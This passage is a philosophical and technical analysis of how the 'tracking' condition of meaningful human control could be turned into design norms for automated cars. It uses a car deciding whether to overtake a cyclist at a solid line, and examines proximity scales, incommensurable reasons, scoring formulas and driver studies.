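A reason's place on the scale depends on time and complexity. The intention to brake comes just before the car slows down and usually has no simpler parts. The plan to drive home extends further into the future and is carried out through many smaller intentions. The scale only orders reasons relative to each other. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars waits about 14 minutes for it to respond, but the intention to avoid a crater is still more proximal than the plan for the journey.

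Mecacci and Santoni de Sio then suggest a rule with two clauses:

1. Set aside any reason that conflicts with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

They illustrate the rule with Lucy, who distrusts technology and so takes the wheel herself to drive home on a foggy winter night. At first her steering does not conflict with any more distal intention, and the car obeys her. Then it detects a wreck in her lane that she cannot see. She intends to drive straight on, but she also plans to get home safely, and she can no longer do both. The first clause excludes the more proximal intention, to drive straight on, so the car cuts the engine and swerves round the wreck. The rule works the same way in Kozlovski's retelling, in which Lucy fails to slow down for an obstruction and the car takes back control.

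If the government had banned manual driving as unsafe, the ban would have been more distal than any of Lucy's own reasons, and the car would never have let her take the wheel.

Lucy's case is easy, however. Both reasons are hers, and she wants to drive straight on only because she thinks it will get her home. If she could see the wreck, she would change her mind. The rule is harder to defend when the conflict would remain even if everyone knew all the facts.

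### When both reasons are distal

In the cyclist case, the passenger's plan to arrive on time is more proximal than the policymaker's decision to forbid crossing the lines. The two conflict, so the first clause excludes the passenger's plan. The rule therefore seems to yield *Follow*, in which the car stays behind the cyclist.

But *Overtake* does not depend on this passenger's plan. Its supporters appeal to the safety of everyone on the road and to travellers' general interest in avoiding delay, which are distal reasons too. The result now depends on where the designers place them:

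- If the values of safe and efficient traffic are more distal than a particular road marking, and passing serves them better here, the first clause excludes the marking and the car passes.
- If the marking is more distal, the car stays behind.
- If they are equally distal, neither excludes the other, and the second clause finds no single most proximal reason to respond to.

One could argue for the first placement because the marking exists to keep traffic safe, or for the second because a legislature already weighed these values when it made the law, but neither argument is about time or complexity.

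A reason's distance also differs from its importance. Suppose a child runs into the road and the passenger grabs the wheel to swerve across the solid line. The intention to swerve is about as proximal as a reason can be. If the traffic law is the most distal reason the designers have listed, the rule keeps the car in its lane. They can prevent this by treating the value of human life as more distal than the law, but they would do so because life is more important.

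Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that their rule favours safety over individual freedom and flexibility, and that other policies might put some proximal reasons first. The scale can therefore help designers state a policy precisely, but it does not determine which policy they should adopt.

### Reasons that stop short of a verdict

Kozlovski doubts that a correct ranking always exists. He starts from comparativism, the view that a choice is rational because of how the reasons for and against the options compare. Any such comparison needs a stated consideration. For example, sushi may be better than pizza in taste, but it is not simply better. Given a consideration, there seem to be only three possibilities: the first option is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. If one option is better, it is rational to choose it, and if they are equally good, it is rational to pick one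 at random.

The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that two options can be "incommensurate", meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not of equal value either. For example, someone might have to choose irrevocably between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, where neither is better. Raz thought nobody could seriously suggest that the two careers have *exactly* the same value. The person's reasons make both careers sensible choices but do not favour one over the other. Raz believed that people are in this position most of the time. Kozlovski calls this situation reasons underdetermination and leaves open what explains it.

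This is different from lacking a common unit. Two cylinders' volumes have a common unit, and the formula πr²h shows which is bigger. Justice has no unit, as Kozlovski points out by imagining one called a "Justone". Yet an immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair and unbiased quotas. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) compares an apple pie with a lifetime's achievement. No unit measures how much each adds to a person's well-being, but the achievement clearly adds more.

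The word "incommensurable" can be confusing. Kozlovski and Chang use it for options without a common unit, while others use it for options that are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* uses it in the second sense and points out that such options do not even have positions in an order. "Unranked" is a clearer word for them.

Kozlovski's main example is a mutiny over unpaid wages, poor conditions or extended service. Some commanders have negotiated with mutineers and others have had them executed. The officer has to consider what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing, and weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Engineers could build a system that gives each factor a number and calculates the ideal response, but Kozlovski finds the idea absurd. In his view, the decision is difficult because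 several responses are valid and no calculation can show that one of them is best, not because the officer lacks information or computing power.

He applies this to the proximity scale. If a "proximity value" is a number that lets all reasons be measured against one another, the designers have to make up a common unit, though there may be no such unit.

Executing a whole unit because it complained about late wages is plainly worse than negotiating, so the reasons in this example do rank some responses. But Kozlovski's argument depends on several responses remaining after the officer has ruled out the bad ones, which seems plausible.

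### Does the scale need numbers?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of reasons matters, so their rule needs an order and a way to detect conflicts, but no unit. Kozlovski thinks a system must measure reasons against one another to find the most proximal one, but things can be ordered without a unit, as when a teacher lines up children by height without a ruler. The objection that the scale invents a unit therefore applies only to a numerical version of it.

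The rule needs no unit because it never trades one reason off against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what the philosopher James Griffin called "trumping", where any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. Under the rule's first clause, every distal reason trumps the more proximal reasons that conflict with it. The law against crossing the line therefore outranks the passenger's plan whether the delay is five minutes or five hours.

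Some designers will want several weaker reasons to be able to outweigh a stronger one, but a ranking alone does not determine when they do. Suppose the road marking ranks first, the interests of the drivers queuing behind second and the passenger's plan third. The marking favours staying, and the other two favour passing. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, the car stays, because 5 is more than 3 + 1. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, the ranking is the same but the car passes, because 5 is less than 4 + 3.

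People can invent a ranking of reasons as easily as a unit for measuring them. An officer who decides that deterrence always comes before reconciliation can choose how to respond to the mutiny without using any numbers. But if that priority does not follow from the reasons themselves, the officer has added it.

### The small-improvement test

Someone might suspect that unranked options are just equally good ones. Chang tests this with desserts. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. The cook then adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally good, the pie with cream would now have to be better than the sorbet. But you may still find that neither tastes better. The argument has four steps:

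1. The plain pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, the pie with cream would be better than the sorbet. Therefore, they are not equally good.

The test works the same way for the mutiny. Suppose the officer finds that neither negotiating nor dismissing the ringleaders is better. Then one soldier gives up a claim to a week's back pay, which makes negotiating slightly cheaper. If the two options had been equally good, this saving would make negotiating the better option, but it hardly seems enough to do so.

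Chang concludes that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. They are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice of pie, so the two desserts are comparable. The difference between a normal bowl and a normal slice is still real, but it favours neither dessert. Raz thinks such options cannot be compared.

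Two other explanations compete with parity. One is ignorance, since one option may be better without anybody knowing which. Chang chose desserts partly to exclude this, because people have authority over what tastes better to them. Nobody has such authority over how to weigh a cyclist's safety against a passenger's delay, so ignorance is harder to exclude for the car. Chang replies that people can often be sure enough to act on their judgement that neither option is better and that the two are not equal. The other explanation is vagueness. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test cannot distinguish incomparable options from those for which "better than" has no sharp boundary.

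Designers face a problem whichever of these explanations is right, because a single score cannot represent the pattern. If a machine gives the pie and the sorbet equal scores, any improvement to the pie makes it rank higher. If the scores differ, the machine already ranks one dessert above the other.

### Scores, and disagreement among scores

Automated cars usually choose their path by giving each option a single score. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes planning software that combines safety, comfort, progress and other aims in a weighted sum and takes the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that the results are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

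A system can instead list every option that no other option beats on all counts. This avoids weights at first, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that the system must eventually act on one option from the list. It then needs an implicit weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human to decide. The list can also include options that should clearly be ruled out. Wang notes that in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, both would be listed, because eating the cake is better in the single respect of providing cake.

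Wang suggests that a machine could recognise unranked options by comparing them under several sets of weights and checking whether every set favours the same option. Suppose staying behind the cyclist scores 1 for obeying the markings and 0 for avoiding delay, while passing scores 0 and 1. One set of weights gives obeying the markings 0.4 and avoiding delay 0.6, and the other reverses these. Passing wins by 0.6 to 0.4 under the first set, and staying wins by 0.6 to 0.4 under the second. The machine treats this difference as a sign that the options are unranked.

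This method meets the small-improvement test. If a slightly shorter delay raises the score of staying on that count from 0 to 0.1, passing still scores higher under the first set of weights, by 0.6 to 0.46, and staying still scores higher under the second. If a much shorter delay raises it to 0.5, staying scores higher under both.

But someone has to decide which sets of weights to include. If the designers allow only weights between 0.55 and 0.65 for the markings, staying comes out best under every set in the original case, and the machine never detects a difficulty. Wang offers the method as a conceptual sketch and has not tested it.

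Designers may not be able to learn the right weights from people's choices, because the usual data don't show when people find options incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who compare options for AI training generally have to state a preference, and can't answer that the options are incomparable. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then talked themselves into it. As Wang says, the record looks the same in each case. An "incomparable" button would help only if people could tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty, and Wang doubts that most can.

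Asking people more careful questions may not produce a ranking either. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) considers someone who wants an emergency rule that saves as many people as possible but also saves members of their own family. When these priorities conflict, the person may be unable to give an answer with any moral authority.

### Four ways to decide anyway

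Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed four main ways to act when the reasons do not rank the options. Each requires something different from the machine and from the people responsible for it.

| Response | The machine has to | People have to |
|---|---|---|
| Precisification | Apply one exact meaning of a vague term | Choose that meaning from the acceptable ones |
| Commitment | Follow a priority that people have adopted | Adopt the priority and stand behind it |
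| Random choice | Recognise unranked options and draw lots | Decide which choices it may settle in this way |
| Abstention | Recognise unranked options and hand over the decision | Be available and make the decision |

Precisification suits people who think vagueness causes the problem. Alex may be balder than Bobby on one acceptable definition of baldness and not on another, and choosing a definition settles the question. "Safer" could be vague in the same way, since it might mean a lower chance of any collision or a lower chance of a serious injury. If following the cyclist risks a minor bump and passing risks a rare head-on crash, the two definitions may favour different acts. A machine can easily apply whichever definition its designers choose, and inspectors can test whether it does, but the choice of definition is still arbitrary. In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang accepts such arbitrary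 tightening where a concept is vague, but denies that vagueness is what makes hard choices hard. If she is right, precisification lets the machine reach an answer but doesn't provide a reason for it.

Chang's own response is commitment. A person who could become either a lawyer or a philosopher can put herself behind the financial security of a legal career and so create a new reason for herself. She can also "drift" into law because it is the easiest path or because it will please her parents. Chang considers both rational, but drifting creates no new reason.

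*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) applies this idea to software that recommends job candidates. Fairness might require that good candidates be recommended at the same rate whether they are women or men, or that all women and all men be recommended at the same rate, and many such definitions conflict in practice. Goodman argues that some of these definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it. A machine could hardly make that commitment itself. Wang knows of no technology that lets AI agents revise their aims as people do, and warns that agents with this ability might adopt aims that conflict with ours.

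It is less clear that a carmaker can commit in Chang's sense. The commitments she describes shape the life of the person who makes them, need nobody else's recognition and can be undone a moment later. A carmaker that commits to *Follow* also shapes the journeys of passengers and cyclists who made no such commitment, and they need to know that the car will behave the same way tomorrow. The company's decision may be legitimate, but only because of something other than its own will, such as a fair procedure or a legal mandate.

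Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, draw on both responses. They treat uncertainty about norms as a problem of vagueness that arises when people design, train and deploy a system, and propose to address it through "sociotechnical commitments".

Random choice is quick and easy, and Wang adds that it may be fairer. It seems fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but wrong for the young man in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Chang denies that two options being on a par could ever justify a coin toss, although saving time might. Random choice is also a practical problem in a car, because other road users have to predict what the car will do. The designers could instead toss the coin once and build the result into every car. The cars would then be predictable, but if a cyclist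 asked why the designers chose this behaviour over the alternative, they could not give a reason.

The fourth response is for the machine to abstain. Kozlovski reads Goodman as proposing that systems make no recommendation when reasons underdetermine the choice. Goodman argues that people should make such choices but does not describe how a system would hand them over, and says there is no obvious way to tell in advance when they will arise. Chang comes closer to proposing a design, since she wants machines to recognise hard choices and bring in a human.

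Abstention could work for the officer, who can read the relevant facts without receiving a recommendation. Kozlovski objects that a system that often abstains may be of little use. If Raz is right about how common these cases are, it would abstain most of the time. Abstention is harder in driving. A car that asked its driver about every hard choice would defeat the purpose of automation and, as Wang says, create serious hazards. A car behind a cyclist also can't do nothing while it waits for an answer. It has to stay behind the cyclist, which is what *Follow* recommends.

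Designers can avoid some of this by handing over the choice earlier. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. The policies balanced the number of deaths against fair access across regions and the distance each organ had to travel. The researchers eliminated those that another policy beat on every count and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers choose, a computer can rank the patients whenever a liver becomes available. The policymakers have time to think, and nobody has to interrupt a surgeon. But they are choosing a general policy, so they may not foresee every case to which the computer will apply it.

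### From unranked acts to conflicting designs

Specification underdetermination can occur without reasons underdetermination, as it does between supporters of *Follow* and supporters of *Ask*, who each rank all the acts. Reasons underdetermination can also occur without specification underdetermination. An officer who faces a single mutiny may find that the reasons don't rank the possible responses, but doesn't have to write a norm for future mutinies.

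However, when a machine will face the same kind of case many times, reasons underdetermination leads to specification underdetermination. Suppose all the designers of a car agree on whose reasons count and what those reasons are. They also agree that the car should stay behind a cyclist if the delay is one minute, and pass if the delay would be twenty minutes and the road is clear, but that the two acts are unranked if the delay is between three and seven minutes. One designer writes a norm that the car must stay in these middle cases, and another writes a norm that it must pass. Both cars respond to the reasons wherever the reasons favour one act, so both norms are adequate, but no car can satisfy both.

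A third designer could write a norm that allows the car to either stay or pass. This norm matches the reasons exactly, but programmers can't work out from it what to build. When the delay is five minutes, a definition, a commitment, a random number or a person's answer will determine whether the car stays or passes, and the designers have to add this to the reasons they agreed on.

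## What have researchers derived from the same requirement?

Researchers at Delft University of Technology, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven formulated the tracking condition, have tried several times to turn it into something engineers can use. These attempts share a theory and sometimes a co-author, but they differ in whose reasons count, which kinds of reason count, and how success is tested.

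The most detailed attempt is Suryana's doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026). It contains interviews with experts about the reasons a car should respond to, formulas for three of those reasons, and studies of how drivers experience control.

### What experts thought a car should consider

Suryana and colleagues invited 35 experts and interviewed 18. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. The researchers did not recruit anyone as a cyclist or passenger. The tracking condition does not imply that experts know best which reasons are relevant, so relying on them was the first choice the researchers made.

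The experts first said what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted their answers into 13 categories of reasons on four levels (normative, strategic, tactical and operational) adapted from the proximity scale. Regulatory compliance, for example, appears on three levels. Cars should follow traffic law as a duty to society (normative), behave like a predictable "good driver" (tactical) and log any red light they run (operational). Other categories include fairness, trip efficiency, comfort, environmental responsibility and adaptation to local customs.

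No new category came up after the 14th interview, which Suryana takes as a sign that the main themes had stabilised. But five of the 13 categories each came from a single expert, three experts in all, so a different group of 18 might well have produced a different list.

Experts also disagreed within categories. Several saw obeying traffic law as a moral baseline. Another thought a car should match the speed of the surrounding traffic if keeping to the posted limit would be more dangerous. Yet the same expert wanted cars to obey the rules at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore them. "Regulatory compliance" is therefore a topic on which people have reasons, and a designer still has to decide what the car should do.

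Next, the experts discussed the car behind the cyclist. The questions analysed in the 2025 paper asked what would happen and why, but some experts also said what *should* happen. Only one, the sole specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said that the car should stay behind. Those who thought it should overtake said that staying behind would hold up traffic, increase emissions or frustrate the passenger. Five experts predicted that the human driver would take over to pass the cyclist, but they did not necessarily mean this as advice to designers.

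Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines from these interviews:

1. The car must always put safety first.
2. If strict obedience to the law would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should act pragmatically, provided that it fully maintains safety.
3. Obeying the law is the default, but the car may deviate from it in limited ways when a rule conflicts with a higher-priority value.

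These guidelines favour *Overtake*. The researchers inferred the order of priority from which reasons the experts combined and which they treated as less important, and Suryana acknowledges that such interpretation remains partly subjective. The guidelines also depend on the assumption that what most of these experts preferred is a good guide to what cars should do. Someone could reasonably give extra weight to the legal specialist's opinion on whether a car may break the law.

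The first guideline is also less definite than it sounds. One of the experts pointed out that a car that accepted no risk might never move. Designers who put safety first still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### From reasons to formulas

In their supervision framework, Suryana and colleagues consider only the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist. Fairness, emissions and the drivers queuing behind are no longer included. At every moment, each of the three has a score between 0 and 1:

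- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays on its own side of the road, and *e*^(−0.2*x*) when it is *x* metres over the centre line.
- The driver's score is 1 until the car has spent ten seconds within 12 m of the cyclist. While it remains that close, the score is *e*^(−0.2(*t* − 10)), where *t* is the total time in seconds.
- The cyclist's score is 1 if the car is more than 8 m away. At a smaller distance *d*, it is *e*^(−0.2(8 − *d*)), multiplied by *e*^(−0.2(*t* − 5)) once the car has spent more than five seconds that close.

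(The supervision paper prints the cyclist's distance formula with its sign reversed, which would raise the score as the car came closer. The later paper on trajectory scoring has it the right way round.)

The researchers chose exponential functions partly because people overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones. The researchers take this bias to imply that perceived risk changes quickly beyond some threshold. The bias is at best indirect evidence about how fast a driver loses patience.

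The supervisor, the program that warns the car's planning software when a score is too low, uses the same threshold of 0.7 for all three people. The formulas also share the same constant, 0.2, which looks even-handed. But the constant applies to seconds for the driver and to metres for the policymaker. The driver's score reaches 0.7 when

*t* = 10 + ln(1/0.7)/0.2 ≈ 11.8 seconds,

which is close to the 11.5 seconds after which the simulated car looked for a new path. The policymaker's score reaches 0.7 only when the car is about 1.8 m over the line. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 m from the line. A car could therefore drive along the middle of the wrong lane with a score of 0.705, which the supervisor would accept.

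The planner's response to a warning also matters. Normally it treats forbidden areas much like obstacles, by giving any path through them a very high penalty. After a warning it can lower that penalty so that it can find a path across the line. The low score shows only that somebody's reason is not being met. The programmers decided that the traffic rule could give way, but they could have told the car to drop further back instead. Suryana and colleagues say that the warning does not resolve conflicts between values, and they leave how to choose among alternatives to later research.

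### Adding up the scores

Their trajectory-scoring paper takes up that question. Simeon Calvert and Giulio Mecacci had already modelled tracking as a sum over individual reasons. Suryana and colleagues add weights, both for each person and for each of that person's reasons. The score of a path *T* is

*S*(*T*) = *B* · Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *S*ᵢ(*T*), where *S*ᵢ(*T*) = Σ_b α_ib *F*_ib(*T*).

Here *F*_ib is how well the path satisfies reason *b* of person *i*, averaged over time. The weight α_ib is that reason's importance to the person, *w*ᵢ is the person's importance, and *B* is a "balance function". In the simulation each person has one reason and a weight of one third. Of the four paths compared earlier, passing with a small gap ranks first with these weights and staying behind ranks last, but other weights can reverse this.

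How far the weights have to change depends on the formulas. Suppose, for illustration, that staying behind lowers the driver's average score by 0.6 and that the cyclist's score is the same either way. If the passing car spends a third of its path 0.8 m over the line, where the policymaker's score is 0.85 instead of 1, the policymaker's average falls by only (1 − 0.85)/3 = 0.05. Staying behind then scores higher overall only if the policymaker has more than 0.6/0.05 = 12 times the driver's weight. If crossing the line at all scored 0, the policymaker's average would fall by a third, and anything above 1.8 times the driver's weight would be enough. The shape of a formula can therefore affect whose reasons prevail as much as the weights do, even though designers appear to make that decision when they set the weights.

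The balance function is meant to prevent designers from ignoring anyone. With *n* people and an ideal set of weights *w*\*, normally equal ones, it is

*B* = (1 − √(Σ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²/*n*) / √(Σ(*w*ᵢ\*)²)) · min(*w*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ\*).

*B* is 1 if everyone has the ideal weight and 0 if anyone has a weight of zero. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, Suryana reports a value of 0.487, although the printed formula gives 0.673 × 0.6 = 0.404.

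Neither value changes the choice of path. *B* depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number. If two paths score 0.8 and 0.7 before balancing, they score about 0.32 and 0.28 afterwards, and the first still wins. A designer who gives the cyclist a weight of 0.01 will get the same path with or without the balance function. If the weight is exactly zero, every path scores zero, so all the paths tie. With fixed weights, no function of this kind can turn a losing path into the winner, although Suryana suggests that designers who want strict compliance may sometimes have to change the balance function as well as the weights. The function would matter if a computer also chose the weights, because it would then push the choice towards equal weights. Whether a passenger's punctuality deserves as much weight as a cyclist's safety is an ethical question, and Suryana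 and colleagues list the assumption of equal weights as a limitation.

Which path scores highest also depends on which paths are compared. With the distances from the supervision study, a car that stayed 13 m behind the cyclist throughout would keep all three scores at 1, so no path that passes the cyclist could score higher under any weights. "Staying behind" came last in the simulation because the simulated car followed the cyclist too closely.

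The formulas do not implement the experts' priorities either. Suryana says nobody has yet integrated the order of priority from the interviews into the scoring. The experts treated safety as non-negotiable, and one of them mentioned keeping an adequate distance from the cyclist. Yet with equal weights, the formulas select the path with the smallest gap, which the scoring paper says shows limited concern for the cyclist. The planner does have to avoid collisions, so it does not ignore safety altogether, but a cyclist can reasonably want more than that from a passing car.

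### Four properties instead of a formula

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted guidance for AI systems in general. Besides automated cars, they had in mind software that scores job applicants from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. They propose four properties for a system of humans and AI:

1. It has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI stays within it.
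2. The humans and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, for example of each other and of the situation.
3. The responsibility that people bear is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The researchers arrived at these properties by a method they describe as "abductive", rather than by deducing them from tracking and tracing. They knew the value they wanted to achieve and the two conditions that were supposed to secure it, so they brainstormed about what kind of system would satisfy those conditions and grouped their ideas into themes. This is a sensible way to invent solutions, but another group could have started from the same conditions and come up with a different number of properties.

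The properties also leave open whose reasons count and which reasons have priority. A *Follow* car and an *Overtake* car could both have all four properties. Each would have an explicit domain and passengers who understood what it would do, and each manufacturer could name the people responsible. The properties give designers a list of things to work on, and they can expose a system that nobody has done this work for. In the hiring example, the employer sets the passing score, but neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation of individual scores. An employer who cannot tell why the software rejected someone can do little to correct it, so under the third property it would be wrong to hold the employer fully responsible unless the software changes.

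### Asking the driver

Another approach is to ask people whether a system responds to their reasons. For one chapter of the thesis, Suryana and colleagues analysed 99 interviews with users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, which steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. They counted a reason as tracked if the car did what the driver expected, such as changing lanes smoothly. Drivers did not always feel unsafe when the car failed to do what they expected, but they always reported low trust and feeling unsafe when it failed to make an expected manoeuvre in a dangerous situation.

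This version of tracking is much narrower than the one in the formulas. A car behind a cyclist would fail to meet it as soon as its driver wanted to pass, whatever the law or the cyclist required.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, published in May 2026, added measurements of what drivers did. Its 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from Delft's student and research community. They wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car drove at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane road, where participants had to overtake nine vehicles travelling at 40 km/h while other vehicles came towards them. They could steer but not brake or accelerate. In every automated trial, the car at some point headed for a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle, and would crash unless the driver intervened.

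Each participant drove once without automation and eight times with it, four times in each of two modes. In "haptic shared control", the driver and the automation could both apply force to the wheel at the same time. In "traded control", the automation gave way when the driver applied more than a small force, and began to return about a second after the driver relaxed. After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that they had sufficient control and that the car understood their intentions.

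The researchers had predicted 15 relations between these ratings and their measurements. They confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The researchers had also expected drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure to feel less in control, but those drivers tended to feel more in control (slope 0.24, *p* = 0.014). The maximum steering force, the jerkiness of the car's path and the closeness of the near miss were not reliably related to the sense of control.

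Drivers who feel in control may become complacent and react late. But this does not fit the comparison between the modes, because participants under shared control reacted faster and also tended to rate their control higher. The researchers suggest instead that late reactions require larger corrections, which feel more like control. A driver who swerves at the last moment may then feel more in control than one who prevented the danger with a slight turn of the wheel. Neither explanation is secure, because the study had only 24 participants, who were similar to one another.

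The one confirmed prediction is also a problem for anyone who wants to measure tracking by ratings. The automation followed a recorded path and never adapted its plan to the driver. Participants could make the car respond to their reasons by steering it, but the automation did not understand their intentions at all. The researchers conclude that careful tuning of the steering forces may be enough to make drivers *feel* understood. A manufacturer required to achieve a high rating could therefore do so without making the automation more responsive to anyone's reasons.

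A driver's rating is good evidence of tracking only if several assumptions hold. The driver has to be the person whose reasons are relevant, or at least know what the other relevant people have reason to want. The driver's reasons also have to be good ones, if Veluwenkamp is right that tracking concerns normative reasons. Finally, the driver has to know how the car would have behaved if those reasons had been different, although a single trip shows only how it did behave. Researchers could test this more directly by giving the same driver a reason to hurry in only some trials and checking whether the car's behaviour changed. The researchers who ran the study accept that perceived control does not prove actual control, and present the study as a first test of their method.

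The simulator study also shows how a requirement can change when researchers try to measure it. The third of the four properties is that responsibility should be in proportion to ability and authority. The study restates this as a requirement that people have *sufficient* ability and authority to control the outcome, and measures it by ratings of the statement "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". These are three different standards. Since the participants could not brake, one could meet the original property by holding them responsible only for steering. The restated version might require giving them a brake, but a comfortable steering wheel might be enough for a high rating.

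### Which of these specifications conflict?

| Attempt | People counted | Kind of reason | Priority rule | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert interviews | Road users, lawmakers, designers, the public and others, as experts described them | Considerations that justify an action | Safety first, law by default | None yet |
| Supervision framework | Policymaker, driver, cyclist | Compliance, impatience, safety and comfort | No score may stay below 0.7 | Scores recover after a new plan |
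| Trajectory scoring | Policymaker, driver, cyclist | The same three | Weighted sum, with equal weights by default | Highest total score |
| Four properties | Whoever is relevant in the context | Whatever is morally relevant there | None | The system has all four properties |
| Tesla interviews | Driver | The manoeuvre the driver expected | None | The driver's account of the trip |
| Simulator study | Driver | The driver's intentions | None | Ratings and steering data |

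Some of these differences exist because the machines differ. A car has to act within seconds and can injure people who never agreed to use it, while an employer can take a day to reconsider an applicant, so driving and hiring are unlikely to need the same safeguards. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* also mentions an earlier study of human–robot teams in a firefighting game, which measured only the tracing condition. That study is consistent with the formulas for the cyclist because the two concern different machines and different halves of the theory.

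Other differences reflect different purposes. The simulator study considers only drivers because it investigates what drivers experience, and it says that future experiments should include other people. The four properties are compatible with the formulas, since a designer could use the properties to decide what a scoring system should cover and who should answer for it.

However, the supervision framework and the trajectory scoring can disagree about the same path. Suppose one path scores 1 for the policymaker, 1 for the driver and 0.6 for the cyclist throughout, and another scores 0.75 for each. With equal weights, the first path wins by 0.87 to 0.75. The supervisor would reject it because the cyclist's score is below 0.7, and would accept the second. They disagree because a weighted sum lets the driver's gain make up for the cyclist's loss, while a threshold does not. The two methods were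 designed to work in sequence, so the car could choose the best-scoring path and immediately receive a warning to find another.

The experts' guidelines can conflict with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rule in a similar way. If designers place traffic law further out on the proximity scale than efficiency, the rule keeps the car behind the cyclist, while the guidelines let it pass when that is safe. The designers would then have to reject either the rule or the guidelines, or change the order of the scale.

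Even methods with different purposes can conflict once regulators use their results to approve cars. Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their scores when deciding whether to approve a vehicle, and the simulator study suggests that manufacturers could submit evaluations like its own as evidence. If a car gave way smoothly whenever its driver steered close past a cyclist, its drivers might well feel understood and in control, while the formula gave the cyclist a low score. The regulator would then have two conflicting results, both from methods derived from the tracking condition, and would have to decide whether the driver's or the cyclist's should count for more.

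## Which added premises complete the derivation, and what could justify them?

Anyone who wants to derive a design norm from the tracking condition needs a premise that the condition does not contain, and so does a regulator who has to choose between the driver's rating and the cyclist's score. Writing out the full argument for one norm shows how many such premises there are.

### An argument for staying behind the cyclist

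The norm to derive is the main part of *Follow*: at a solid line, the car must stay behind the cyclist. The argument starts from the tracking condition, that the car must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and adds six premises:

1. Responding: a car responds to a set of reasons only if, often enough, it does what they favour on balance, and would do something else if they favoured something else.
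2. People: the relevant people are the policymaker, the cyclist and the passenger.
3. Kind of reason: their relevant moral reasons are the good reasons they have, whatever they happen to want. These are the policymaker's ban on crossing, the cyclist's safety and the passenger's interest in arriving on time.
4. Priority: when the ban or the cyclist's safety conflicts with arriving on time, the reasons on balance favour obeying the ban and keeping the cyclist safe.
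5. Facts: at this solid line, the car can either pass or stay behind. If it passes, it breaks the ban or endangers the cyclist. If it stays behind, it does neither, but the passenger arrives late.
6. Tolerance: "often enough" means every time.
7. Therefore, whenever the car comes up behind a cyclist in these conditions, it must stay behind.

The argument is valid. The premises about people and kind of reason identify three reasons, and the premises about priority and facts imply that these reasons favour staying behind. The car therefore responds to them only if it stays behind every time. The tracking condition requires the car to respond to them, so it must stay behind every time. This last step also assumes that if the car must do something, it must do whatever that requires, which few people would dispute here.

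Without the priority premise, the conclusion does not follow, because the ban is a reason to stay and the passenger's meeting is a reason to pass. If a designer instead assumes that punctuality takes priority over a ban whenever crossing would endanger nobody, the same people, reasons and facts lead to *Overtake*, provided the oncoming lane is clear.

Without the tolerance premise, the derivation shows only that the car must stay behind "often enough". Suppose a fleet meets this situation 10,000 times a year and its cameras mistake the solid line for a broken one once in every thousand cases. The fleet then crosses illegally ten times a year, and nobody can tell whether it complies. The premise as written requires the car to stay behind "every time", which no fleet will achieve, so a regulator would have to replace that phrase with a number.

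Tolerance can also concern how far a car may depart from what someone's reasons favour. In the supervision framework of Suryana and colleagues, each person's score has to reach a minimum, which can differ from person to person. If designers raised the policymaker's minimum to 1, the supervisor would reject any path that crossed the line at all, so a car that had been allowed to *Overtake* would have to *Follow*.

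### Being right and having the authority to decide

Someone could accept all six premises and still ask who was entitled to adopt them. A human driver who crosses a solid line makes a trade-off for one trip, but as Suryana and colleagues point out, the makers of automated cars have to build such trade-offs into every vehicle.

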